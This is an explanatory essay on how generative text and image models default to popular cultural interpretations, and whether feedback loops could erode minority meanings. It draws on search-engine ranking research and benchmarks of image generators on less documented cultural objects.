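# Generative AI and the loss of less common cultural interpretations

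## How a generative model settles on one meaning, and how a meaning could be lost

Generative AI models produce text, pictures or other media in answer to a written request, called a prompt, by drawing on statistical patterns in very large collections of existing writing and images. Much of what people ask for has more than one meaning. Brides wear white in some places and red in others, and breakfast may be bacon and eggs or canjeero, a Somali flatbread. An interpretation is a meaning or depiction that a word, symbol, practice or scene has for some community. The popular association is the interpretation most often paired with a term in a model's data, and a minority interpretation is one that is rare in those data. An interpretation shared by many millions of people can still be rare in the data, because their community may have put little online.

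When a prompt doesn't specify which meaning is intended, models usually return the popular one. Scholars in computing and the humanities worry that as people publish this output and later models learn from it, other interpretations could become harder to get from models and eventually unfamiliar to people. This worry depends on claims about both software and people, and the evidence for the claims about software is much stronger.

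### From frequency to association

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a passage. It assigns a probability to every word that might follow, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After billions of these adjustments, the model has recorded which words tend to appear together. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, explain this with the word "fjord". A model trained mostly on American data will link it to Norway and to water, but probably also to the Disney film *Frozen* and to cruises. A model trained only on a fjord town's newspaper would be more likely to link it to ferries, bridges and fishing. Image generators acquire their associations in a similar way, from pictures paired with captions.

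A generative model is shaped by how often meanings appear in the training mix its developers assemble, not by how often they appear in the world or even on the web. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but on less than half of a much larger collection of web pages.

A model that reproduced its data faithfully would still be fairly varied. If a fifth of the wedding pictures in its data showed a red dress, so would a fifth of the wedding pictures it generated. Actual models are less varied than their data. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) traces the loss of diversity in large language models first to gaps in the data and then to the models' failure to capture all the variety the data do contain. Next-word prediction cannot be the whole explanation, though *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) attributes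 the loss to it because it favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. A perfect predictor would give a one-in-five meaning a probability of one in five, and random draws from it would keep that share, so something else must favour the common meanings. Some systems discard the less likely words before drawing. Post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, often using human preferences, reduces variety further, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) names this stage as the cause that earlier studies have identified most consistently.

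### What the prompt leaves out

A tilt of this kind matters more because people do not always spell out what they want, and with pictures they could not. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to show. One of their examples is "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet", where both the food and the animal depend on where she lives. In another, "a man counting money in a car", the banknotes, the number plate and the side the steering wheel is on all depend on a country that the description does not name. Someone who writes "a wedding" can leave out the clothes, but a realistic picture has to show the couple wearing something.

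Such a request is an underspecified prompt, and the system's response to it is its default. Hutchinson and his co-authors expected a model given such a prompt to be "likely to revert to correlations in its training data". Their position paper had only a handful of sample images, but later measurements support this expectation. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, asked the image model Flux-1 for "people getting married" and found that the images leaned towards Western settings and white couples. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared five image models and reported that prompts that didn't name a country produced modern-looking scenes resembling the United States.

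Text models have the same tendency. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", without naming a country. In the languages other than English, 50% of responses included the answer that is correct for the United States. If the models had treated the countries that share each language evenly, the figure would have been 26%, because some of those countries have the same answer as the United States. The 26% comes from the benchmark's answer key, so the gap doesn't measure how far output departs from training data. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of responses. In another 17.5%, the model gave both the correct local answer and the American one.

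In the same experiment, post-training raised the American share but also made the treatment of countries that share a language more even. Answers to questions in Spanish, for example, favored the biggest countries less. Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both changes to the tuned models listing more possible answers, which nearly always include the American one.

In workshops for *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants from many countries saw that the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Most found this a problem. Some accepted that an ambiguous request needs a default and objected only to the default always being Western. Hutchinson and his co-authors had already proposed two ways to handle ambiguous prompts. A system can keep the picture as vague as the words, for instance with stick figures or blurred backgrounds, or it can return a set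 of pictures that covers the possible readings. The second is easier to build, but somebody has to decide which readings to include.

### The worry, and a reply to it

Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture in Bergen, Norway, illustrates the broader worry in *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, an essay in the Winter 2024 issue of the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. When she searched in Norwegian for instructions on installing a dryer, most of the results assumed a gas dryer. Norwegians don't use gas dryers, so she concluded that the results were machine translations of foreign pages. She also discusses *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a children's book and musical by Thorbjørn Egner that most people who grew up in Norway or Denmark after 1955 know well. In the story, three comical thieves steal food because they are hungry, a kind policeman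 and the townspeople reform them, and they later save the town from a fire. Rettberg thinks the story supports a justice system that puts rehabilitation before punishment, and she fears that generative AI "might well bury stories like Cardamom Town" under American ones.

The essay offers a forecast and an anecdote. It gives no evidence that Norwegian families had stopped reading the book, which has a theme park in Kristiansand. The dryer story even ends reassuringly, because staff at a neighbourhood hardware store still knew how Norwegian dryers work.

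Rettberg later tested part of the idea. She and Wigers had OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, fifty for each of 236 countries, asking only for "a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", or Ghanaian, or Angolan. Most shared one plot, in which the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor trouble by reviving tradition and organising a community event. Twenty of the fifty Norwegian stories were titled "The Whispering Pines". In the best-known Norwegian folktales, by contrast, the hero Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. This is good evidence that one model defaults to a narrow range of stories. Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether their prompt caused some of the sameness, and they did not study what stories Norwegians read or tell.

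The magazine printed a reply, *Drowning in a Mechanical Chorus* (2024), by an associate professor of English and comparative literature at Columbia University. The professor accepts the examples but attributes them to causes outside the software, arguing that English dominates search results because it dominates software, medicine and science, and that no engineering can make a model fairer than the world it represents. A model that learned from Norwegian folktales and children's books would, in the professor's view, serve Norwegians better. The professor is more concerned that there may soon be more machine text than human text, which would make new voices hard to hear. Even so, the professor is confident that human creativity will survive, and cites chess, which became livelier after computers began playing it.

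*From remembering to shaping* (2026) gives some support to the point about local material. Participants used an image model to recreate the architecture of Shanghai. The standard model produced stock Chinese scenery and missed Haipai, the city's own hybrid style, while a version tuned on local material did better. This also counts against the claim that engineering can do nothing, because choosing the data is an engineering decision. The chess comparison is weaker than it seems, because chess flourished when people kept playing one another, and whether people will keep telling their own stories is disputed.

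### Five links

The feared feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or the people that shape its later outputs, has five links.

1. The data are skewed, so that one interpretation appears far more often than the rest.
2. The model's output is more concentrated than its data.
3. Users accept the default and publish it.
4. The published output returns, either as training data for later models or through search, when a system fetches web pages and uses them in its answer.
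5. People stop making, requesting or teaching the other interpretation, and the next round of data is more skewed than the last.

Proving one link in the loop does not prove the next, and the loop fails if any link fails. A user who rejects the bacon and eggs and asks again for canjeero breaks the loop at publication. A developer who weights or filters the training data can break it where published output returns to the model.

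Writers on the subject have often gone straight from the model's output to its later consequences. In *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) gave the hypothetical example of a request for "a beautiful landscape" that returns something like a European Romantic painting, and warned that stereotyped images could corrupt later datasets. They distinguished the risks researchers had observed from those they only anticipated.

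Model-written text that could return to training data is now common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined more than five million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in the software that detects machine text. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages open to automated collection contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was 27.5% among the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% among the few hundred most central ones. It was higher for English pages than for pages in other languages. These figures are only an upper limit on the return, because a page that a person wrote and a model tidied may keep a minority interpretation intact, and developers filter web text before training on it.

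Researchers know least about what people then do. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on the Hakka language and culture, treats the feedback as plausible but conditional, and its connection to community practices as an open empirical question. It also allows for the opposite outcome, in which AI assistance leads people to produce more in a minority language without much loss of variation.

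### Three kinds of absence

A meaning that has "disappeared" may be missing from a model's outputs, from the model itself, or from people's memory. Each kind of absence takes a different test to detect, and the first two are easy to confuse.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows that cultural knowledge can be missing from a model's answers but still present in the model. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered green when the question specified pumpkins in Japan. On the paper's multiple-choice tests in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, most models scored more than ten percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, produced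 much of the same improvement.

This kind of absence is therefore easy to remedy, at least for a user who knows that there is something to ask for. But when Veselovsky and colleagues had the models write stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and more stereotyped, so a minority interpretation produced on request may also be stereotyped.

Showing that an interpretation is absent from a model is harder, because a better prompt might still produce it. The strongest sign of absence is repeated failure despite exact instructions. A Rohingya man from Myanmar told the *Back to the Communities* workshop that he had tried almost every AI platform with precise descriptions, and that the faces and objects they produced were never Rohingya. He could see at once that they were wrong, so he still had the interpretation that the platforms failed to produce.

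Cultural loss means that a community stops making, using or passing on a meaning or practice, and only absence from people's memory counts as such a loss. Counting model outputs cannot show that it has happened. It can also happen without AI, and a model trained on old books may describe a custom that nobody keeps any more.

### An illustration in numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on the last link. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real model.

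Suppose a term has two interpretations, and the minority one has a share *q* of 20% in the data. The model sharpens the difference according to the formula

S(q) = q^g / (q^g + (1 − q)^g)

where *g* sets the strength of the effect. At *g* = 1 the output matches the data. Take *g* = 1.5. The odds of the minority interpretation in the data are 1 to 4; raised to the power 1.5 they become 1 to 8, which is a share of one in nine, or 11.1%. Suppose further that half of all new material is model output, and that each new model learns only from the latest round.

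In one version, people keep producing the minority interpretation 20% of the time whatever the models do, so its next share is half of 20% plus half of S(q). In the other version, people copy what they see, so they produce it at its share in the last round, *q*, and its next share is half of *q* plus half of S(q).

| Round | People keep their practice | People copy what they see |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
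| 1 | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| In the long run | about 12.6% | towards zero |

If people keep their practice, the decline stops once the model gives the minority interpretation in only about one answer in twenty. A study of the model's outputs would then look alarming, even though the community's practice has not changed. If people copy the model instead, the share falls every round, because S(q) is smaller than *q* for any share below one half.

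The amount of machine text matters less than one might expect. If it makes up a quarter of new material instead of half, the share settles at about 17% where people keep their practice. Where they copy, the share still falls toward zero, but more slowly, reaching 11.6% after four rounds. A mixed population loses less than the second version suggests. With half the people copying, half keeping their practice, and machine text again at half, the share levels off near 8.5%. If the models stopped producing text after the fourth round, the share would return immediately to 20% where people had kept their practice, but stay at 5.2% where they had copied.

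The arithmetic leaves out that developers keep old data, that communities sometimes respond to neglect by producing more, and that rare items can drop out by chance when models train on earlier models' output. The first round gives the same figure in both versions, 15.6%, so an early fall in the data would not show which version applies. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what people make and teach when no model is involved, and the record of search engines, image generators and writing assistants provides only some of it.

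## Search engine ranking: do popular pages push out the rest?

In the early 2000s, researchers described a feedback loop in web search that closely resembles the one now feared from generative AI. Search engines put pages with many incoming links near the top of their results. People who write web pages find these popular pages and link to them, which pushes them higher, while few people see new or obscure pages. Some writers called the expected dominance of popular pages "googlearchy". Frieze and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment*, called the process a "virtuous circle of limelight" and warned that it can be brutal to new pages.

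The researchers who debated whether popular pages push out the rest counted links and visits. Their results apply to the loss of interpretations only by analogy, because one page can describe several interpretations and thousands of pages can repeat the same one. But they reduced the question to one number, the rate at which visits grow with links, and measured it.

### The case for entrenchment

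Google built its early ranking around PageRank, which scores a page higher when other high-scoring pages link to it. A page's PageRank is roughly the chance that a person following links at random would be on that page at any given moment.

For *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

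This is good evidence that well-linked pages gain links faster, but it doesn't show that search engines are responsible, because people who never used one would also come across well-linked pages more often. Cho and Roy recognised this problem. They could not observe a web without search, so they compared two imaginary ones. In the first, people only follow links, and visits to a page are proportional to its popularity, meaning the share of users who like it. In the second, people discover pages only through a single search engine that always lists the same pages in order of popularity, and visits are proportional to popularity to the power of 9/4. If 90% of users like one page and 10% like another, the first page gets 9 times as many visits as the second when people follow links, and 140 times as many when they search.

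They then followed a new page of the highest quality, meaning that everyone who visits it will like it. At the start, only one user in 100 million does. The page became popular within 25 units of time among people who follow links. Among people who search, it took 1,650 units, 66 times as long, and then its popularity rose almost all at once.

The 66-fold delay depends on everybody seeing the same list. Cho and Roy conceded that this assumption is unrealistic for search in general, because different queries bring up different pages. They defended the assumption for the results of a single query, such as "XML".

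### From links to visits

In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) re-derived the prediction from their own data before testing it. Their four-step derivation uses *k* for the number of links to a page, *p* for its PageRank, *r* for its rank in the results and *t* for its traffic, the share of all clicks that lead to it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

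1. In two large samples of the web, PageRank was on average proportional to the number of links, so *p* ∝ *k*. For people who only follow links, traffic is proportional to PageRank, which gives *t* ∝ *k*.
2. A page's rank depends on how many pages have a higher PageRank. The number of pages at a given PageRank falls as *p*^−2.1. Adding up all the pages above that point changes the exponent by one, so *r* ∝ *p*^−1.1.
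3. People mostly click on results near the top. In a log of 7 million queries to AltaVista, an early search engine, clicks fell with rank as *t* ∝ *r*^−1.63.
4. Putting step 2 into step 3 gives *t* ∝ (*p*^−1.1)^−1.63 = *p*^1.79, and since *p* ∝ *k*, traffic grows as about *k*^1.8.

Cho and Roy had estimated both exponents at 3/2, which multiply to give their combined exponent of 9/4. Its exact value matters less than whether it exceeds 1. If it does, a well-linked page draws more than its proportional share of visits, some of those visitors link to it, and its lead grows. The combined exponent plays the same role as *g* in the invented example of a minority interpretation that starts with a 20% share.

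| Account | Exponent | Visits to a page with ten times the links of another |
|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | 1 | 10 times as many |
| People only search, by the estimate of Fortunato and colleagues | 1.8 | about 63 times |
| People only search, by the estimate of Cho and Roy | 2.25 | about 178 times |
| Measured traffic, over part of the range | 0.8 | about 6 times |

The last row comes from a test on 28,164 web pages. Fortunato and colleagues drew 26,124 of them at random through a Yahoo service and took the other 2,040 from the sites with the most traffic. Yahoo supplied the number of links, and the traffic data came from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. Traffic grew more slowly than links, and hardly grew at all among the most heavily linked sites, although the researchers had expected it to grow faster than links (an exponent above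 1). The journal version, *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006), reports an exponent of about 0.8 for the part of the curve that a single exponent fits.

"Mitigation", in the paper's second title, is closer to this result than "egalitarian", in the title of the first version. "Egalitarian" is too strong because a page with ten times the links still had about six times the visits.

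### Why narrow queries help obscure pages

The simple prediction assumes that every search returns the whole web in order of popularity. With a million pages and clicks falling with rank *r* as *r*^−1.63, the top-ranked page would get about six billion times as many clicks as the last. Real queries match far fewer pages. If the most popular and least popular pages both appear in a list of ten, the most popular gets only about 43 times as many clicks as the least popular.

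If a query matches one page in a thousand, regardless of popularity, the web's 800th most popular page will have, on average, fewer than one page above it when it appears in the results. Fortunato and colleagues found by simulation that under these conditions the thousand most popular pages all have about the same chance of a click, and popularity affects that chance only below that point. More generally, if queries match a share *h* of all pages, the top 1/*h* pages are about equally likely to be clicked, so this group is larger for narrower queries.

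They then took 200,000 real AltaVista queries, looked up how many pages each one matched, and simulated 4.5 million searches with the same mix of broad and narrow queries. The simulated curve followed the measured traffic closely across a ten-thousandfold range, including the flattening at the top. The fit is impressive for a simple model that ranks pages by PageRank alone.

The model also assumes that a page's chance of matching a query is unrelated to its popularity. This assumption favors minority interpretations. A page about canjeero may rank first in searches for canjeero, but it will still get few visits if few people search for the word.

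The traffic data have weaknesses too, most of which Fortunato and colleagues point out. Toolbar users may not have been typical web users. Alexa reported traffic for whole sites, so the researchers had to pair each site's traffic with the links to its main page. The link counts were search engines' own estimates. Most importantly, the data combine visits from search results with visits from links, bookmarks and emails, and were collected when everybody already had search engines. They show that traffic was less concentrated than the simple prediction, but not that search engines were the cause. Fortunato and colleagues mention that people may see less need to link to popular sites if search engines make them easy to find, which could also explain the pattern.

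*Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018) measured how far different online channels steer people towards popular sites. All of them did so, but search engines did it no more than the others, and less than social media. So the extra harm that Cho and Roy predicted from search had not appeared.

### One list can still freeze

The two sides contradict each other less than it seems, because Cho and Roy's argument applies within the results of one query, while the levelling effect appears across many different queries. The same popular pages can stay at the top of the results for a broad query even if search as a whole spreads visits widely.

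In *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) modelled a website that sorts a fixed set of links into a single list by clicks. People are more likely to look at the higher links, and each link has a constant chance of being relevant to whoever looks at it. They proved that the order eventually stops changing. Several final orders are usually possible, and which one results depends on chance, so a less relevant link can stay above a better one permanently. The more strongly people favour the top of the list, the more such outcomes there are.

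Requests such as "wedding" and "breakfast" are like this single list, because many people type the same word and mean different things by it. The levelling that Fortunato and colleagues describe comes from people who type narrower requests.

Popularity ranking can also help a rare kind of item, if enough people are looking for it. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) had 786 people each choose one picture from a list of 20 buttons, some for cats and some for dogs. The dogs started at the bottom. The order stayed fixed for some participants, while for others the site re-sorted the list by the number of clicks so far.

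| Dog pictures among the 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

When pictures were sorted by clicks, three dog pictures together drew more clicks than seventeen did. With only three, the people who want dogs all click on the same three pictures, which rise to the top. People with no preference then click on them because they are at the top. With seventeen, the same clicks are divided among too many pictures for any one to rise far.

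Dogs were scarce on the list, but more participants called themselves dog people (55%) than cat people (30%). A minority interpretation often lacks that advantage. In simulations, Germano and colleagues still found the effect, though weaker, when seven times as many users preferred the common kind as the rare kind.

An earlier model by Germano and Sobbrio (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, produced the same advantage for scarce items among people looking up a fact, such as whether to vaccinate a child. This can be harmful, since a handful of sites with false information can attract more readers because they are few. In the model, ranking by popularity led people to the truth better than a random order did, provided that they were well enough informed and didn't care too much for sites that agreed with them. Germano and Sobbrio add that their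 case for showing everyone the same ranking may fail where people want different things, as when they choose a place for dinner. Breakfasts and weddings are closer to that case, because they have no single right answer, so the popularity of one version is no evidence against another.

### Leaving some places to chance

Cho, Roy and three other researchers proposed a remedy in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey et al., 2005). They suggested that a search engine should fill about one place in ten at random with pages that no user has yet seen, and the rest with pages in order of popularity, as before. The first result could stay fixed, since people who search for a university expect its home page there.

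Giving some places in the ranking to randomly chosen unknown pages helps users discover good ones, but it also displaces pages that people are known to like, and most new pages are not very good. Pandey and colleagues simulated a community of 10,000 pages and 1,000 users to find the right balance. With strict popularity ranking, most good pages were almost unknown for most of their existence. Ten per cent randomness brought most of the possible gain in the average quality of the pages people visited.

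They also ran a live test on a website of jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers visited the site, where they could rate each item as funny, neutral or not funny. One group saw an ordinary popularity ranking. For the other group, the site placed all the items that nobody had yet viewed in random order, starting at position 21. This was a milder change than the paper recommends, which is to randomize one in ten places near the top. In the last 15 days, the share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the group with the random items.

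This is the only intervention on a ranking loop here that was tested with real users, and it had a large effect. But the study measured success by how much the average visitor enjoyed what they saw, and the random places went only to items that nobody had viewed. After the first view, an item had to compete on popularity like the rest. A joke that delights one visitor in fifty would be shown at first and then fall in the ranking. A system would therefore have to keep a place open for a minority interpretation even after its first showing.

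Germano and colleagues raise a different objection. If a ranking adds more items of a rare kind, the people who want that kind may split their clicks among them, so that none rises in the ranking. Adding more random items could then reduce the total attention the rare kind gets. This fits their picture experiment, though they did not test random placement directly.

### From a list to a single answer

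A search engine lists several pages at once, each written by somebody. A page low on the list is hard to find, but its author's account of a custom is still intact for anyone who scrolls down, as people sometimes do. By the AltaVista exponent, the second page of results gets about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth gets about 2% as many. A generative model commonly gives one answer, so whatever would have come second gets no attention.

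Models do vary their answers, but variation between users is a poor substitute for showing each user several interpretations. Suppose a minority interpretation makes up a tenth of what a system returns. A list of ten results can include it once, so every user has the chance to notice it. If a model gives one answer at a time, one user in ten receives the minority interpretation and the other nine may never learn that it exists. Random placement also causes more trouble in a single answer, because an unwanted item is the entire response rather than one line out of ten, and the user has to ask again.

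The difference shrinks when a model gives several readings of a request, whether prompted to or not, as the models in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test sometimes did. Assistants that search the web before answering can also restore the links, although some of the pages they find will be machine-written.

*A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant* (2023) looked at what Google returns for "Buddhism" in different languages and found that each language community received the view dominant in its own culture. YouTube and Wikipedia also differed by language. The other views were all on the web and could be found by searching in another language, but a person searching in one language had no sign that they were missing. This finding is more relevant to the loss of less common interpretations than any count of links, and it suggests that a page of ten results can repeat a single interpretation.

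The dog pictures rose in the search results because people who wanted dogs could see some and click on them. A user who wants canjeero can't do that if a generative model returns only bacon and eggs. They can ask again or give up, but if they give up, there is no record of what they wanted.

Search engines and generative models differ most in how they handle narrow queries, which reduced the advantage of popular pages in Fortunato and colleagues' account. A search engine of that period selected the pages that matched the query before ranking them. A search for "canjeero" therefore excluded nearly every page about bacon and eggs, however many links those pages had. A generative model has no such selection step. Including the word in a prompt makes Somali food more likely in the output, but the popular association still influences the rest of the response. Naming a country was enough for many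 of Veselovsky and colleagues' questions, but precise descriptions did not help the Rohingya workshop participant. When a search engine finds no matching page, it returns an empty list, so the user at least knows that something is missing. An image generator still returns a picture, which a user who doesn't know the culture may assume is accurate.

So a narrow request can bring up a minority interpretation only if the user knows its name and the system responds to that name. The first condition applied to search engines as well. Rettberg could have added a word to exclude gas dryers, but only because she already knew they were wrong for Norway. A person who has never heard of canjeero has no reason to type it, even if the best page about it ranks first for that word. Search engines that matched words met the second condition almost automatically, but image generators have to be tested one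 name at a time.

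## Asking image generators for objects from less documented cultures

Banku is a dumpling from Ghana. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie et al., 2025) asked image generators for "an image of banku" and got a bank. When the prompt added "from Ghana", the result was a man. The generators produced something that looked like food only when the prompt also called banku a type of dumpling, and Ghanaian raters thought it was a generic dumpling that had little to do with their own cooking.

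Unlike someone who asks only for "breakfast", this user has named the dish and still gets something else.

### What each added detail buys

Rege and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 test items from 64 countries, with 50 each from architecture, art, celebrations, clothing, food and famous people. They took the items from Wikimedia Commons, the picture library behind Wikipedia, and needed at least four real pictures of each for comparison, so the benchmark covers less documented cultures but not undocumented ones.

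The benchmark also leaves out names with several meanings, such as "damper", which is both an Australian bread and a device that suppresses vibrations. Popular meanings compete most directly with less common ones in these names, so the benchmark probably understates how hard some things are to request.

The researchers wrote increasingly detailed prompts for each item. For the Chinese dumpling jiaozi, they asked for "an image of jiaozi", then added "a type of dumpling", "from China", or both. They wanted to know how much each addition changed the picture, because extra words should make little difference if the name alone is enough.

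To measure this, they used software that converts a picture into a long list of numbers describing its content. Two pictures are similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction, with 1 as the highest score. The first measure, *s*(name), is the similarity between pictures generated from the name alone and pictures generated from the kind of object alone, for instance "banku" and "dumpling". Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 and banku scored 0.49. The second measure shows what the added detail contributes:

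added detail = 0.5 + *s*(name and kind) − *s*(name)

The 0.5 only shifts the scale. A result of 0.5 means adding "a type of dumpling" made no difference, and a higher result means the model needed the hint. If the hint raised banku's similarity from 0.49 to, say, 0.80, the result would be 0.81.

This is a useful measure of how hard a meaning is to request, and it needs no photographs of the real object. But it compares a model's pictures only with each other, so a model that drew the same generic dumpling for every name would get an excellent score. The measure was similarly misleading for tallarín saltado, a Peruvian noodle dish. Adding the hint barely changed the picture from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), suggesting that the name alone was enough to get the dish. But Peruvian raters gave the picture 1 out of 5, and one wrote that the noodles "look like worms".

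The measure was compared with human judgements across all 300 items using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning no relationship. For two models from 2024, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the more an item needed the hint, the less its pictures tended to look like the real thing to raters, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.37. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 there was almost no relationship. Comparing the pictures with real photographs tracked human judgements more closely, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The added-detail measure can therefore give a rough picture of a whole collection but is a poor guide to any one dish.

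### How people from each country rated the pictures

Rege and colleagues recruited three people of the relevant nationality to judge each item for each of the three models, for a total of 2,700 surveys. The pictures came from prompts that gave only the item's name. Raters first compared a generated picture with four real ones without being told what it was supposed to show. They then learned the name and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the picture was to show that item and how likely they were to find such a thing in their country.

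The average rating for showing the right item was 2.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.3 for FLUX.1 and 2.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Ratings were low almost everywhere. Items from richer countries scored higher than items from poorer ones, but by at most 0.24 points. With FLUX.1, North American items averaged 2.97, while items from Africa, Asia and Europe each averaged about 2.26, within 0.02 points of one another. The models also struggle with specific objects from richer countries. For example, a request for a Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, produced mountains and fjords.

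The survey question about whether such a thing can be found in the country can reward a model for replacing an object with familiar scenery. The costume prompt produced a landscape, and one Norwegian rater gave the picture 1 out of 5 for cultural fit because it contained no clothing. Another noted that it wasn't a costume but gave it 5 because the landscape belongs to Norwegian heritage. The German phrase "Zwölf Glaubensartikel" (twelve articles of faith) produced a forest, which raters scored at 4.7 because their country has forests like it. The question about whether the picture shows the named item is a better guide.

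Stable Diffusion 3.5 did slightly better on these items than its predecessor, whereas newer models should do worse if less common meanings are becoming harder to request. The improvement was small compared with the models' general improvement. On a public site where people choose between pictures, the two models' ratings imply that the newer one would win about 93% of the time. Those comparisons use detailed prompts, so the ratings depend more on following instructions and producing attractive pictures than on depicting a single unfamiliar word correctly. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

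### How often a name appears in the training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is useful for research because its developers trained it on LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions. Rege and colleagues counted how often each item's name appears in those captions and compared the counts with the raters' judgements of whether the generated pictures showed the right item.

| Kind of item | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
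|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Celebrations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Clothing | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Famous people | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Architecture | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Art | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

For food, celebrations and clothing, the more often a name appeared in the data, the better the picture tended to be. This supports the first link of the feedback loop more directly than most evidence on image generators, because the researchers could inspect the data as well as the output. They suspect the correlations are weak for art and architecture because many of those names hardly appear at all, so their frequencies vary too little to explain much of the difference in picture quality.

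Only the table's first column compares a model with its own training data. The developers of the other two models have not published theirs, so LAION stands in for what is common on the web. The counts come from a later release of LAION, from which its publishers had removed illegal material. A caption can also contain the right name when the picture is misleading, and the counts would not show this.

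### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

The image generator may have learned what banku looks like but still fail to show it, just as the model in Veselovsky and colleagues' test had learned about green pumpkins but left them out of its answer. In that case, better prompts or a change to the generator's internal workings might be enough. If the generator never learned what banku looks like, developers need more pictures of it.

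We can't tell from the three banku pictures which of these is true. The third picture looked more like food, but the word "dumpling" alone could explain that. A cleaner test would ask for "a type of dumpling from Ghana" without the name. If the pictures came out the same, that would suggest the word "banku" had no effect. Some of Rege and colleagues' other examples are clearer evidence of missing knowledge. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew ceramic diyas, which are small oil lamps, correctly from the name. But the prompt "jebena, from Ethiopia", which asks for a coffee pot, produced images that didn't resemble pottery.

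In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that cultural knowledge is often present in image models but only weakly activated. They tested two multilingual models, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, with prompts in the languages of 15 regions. One set of prompts named only an object, such as a building or a dress, and the other added a cultural description, such as "Italian". Two other AI models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each picture as coming from one of the 15 regions or as unrecognisable. The score is the percentage of correct classifications, and random guessing would score about 6%.

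The researchers then looked for the source of the difference. An image model processes the words of a prompt in a series of steps called layers. In each model, they found one layer where cultural descriptions affected the noun much more than in the neighbouring layers. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break that layer's activity into thousands of separate features, which they call neurons. A different handful of neurons responded strongly to each culture's descriptions.

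| Prompt and treatment | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Object with cultural description | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| With description, cultural neurons switched off | 12.0% | 7.7% |
| With description, random neurons switched off | 42.5% | 33.0% |
| Object only, cultural neurons amplified | 30.1% | 33.9% |
| Object only, small trained addition to the layer | 32.7% | 36.6% |

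Switching off the neurons that Shi and colleagues had identified almost eliminated the effect of the description, while switching off the same number at random made little difference. This is strong evidence that the neurons help to produce a recognisable cultural style. When a prompt named only the object, the researchers instead multiplied the activity of these neurons by seven, which required no retraining of the image model. In PEA-Diffusion, this produced most of the improvement that an explicit description would have. Training a small addition to the same layer did slightly better, and fifty people with expertise in cultural studies preferred the pictures from the modified models.

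On 100 captions from outside the benchmark, amplification helped less, raising the score from 15% to 22% in PEA-Diffusion and from 15% to 20% in AltDiffusion. The trained addition did better, scoring 35% and 32%.

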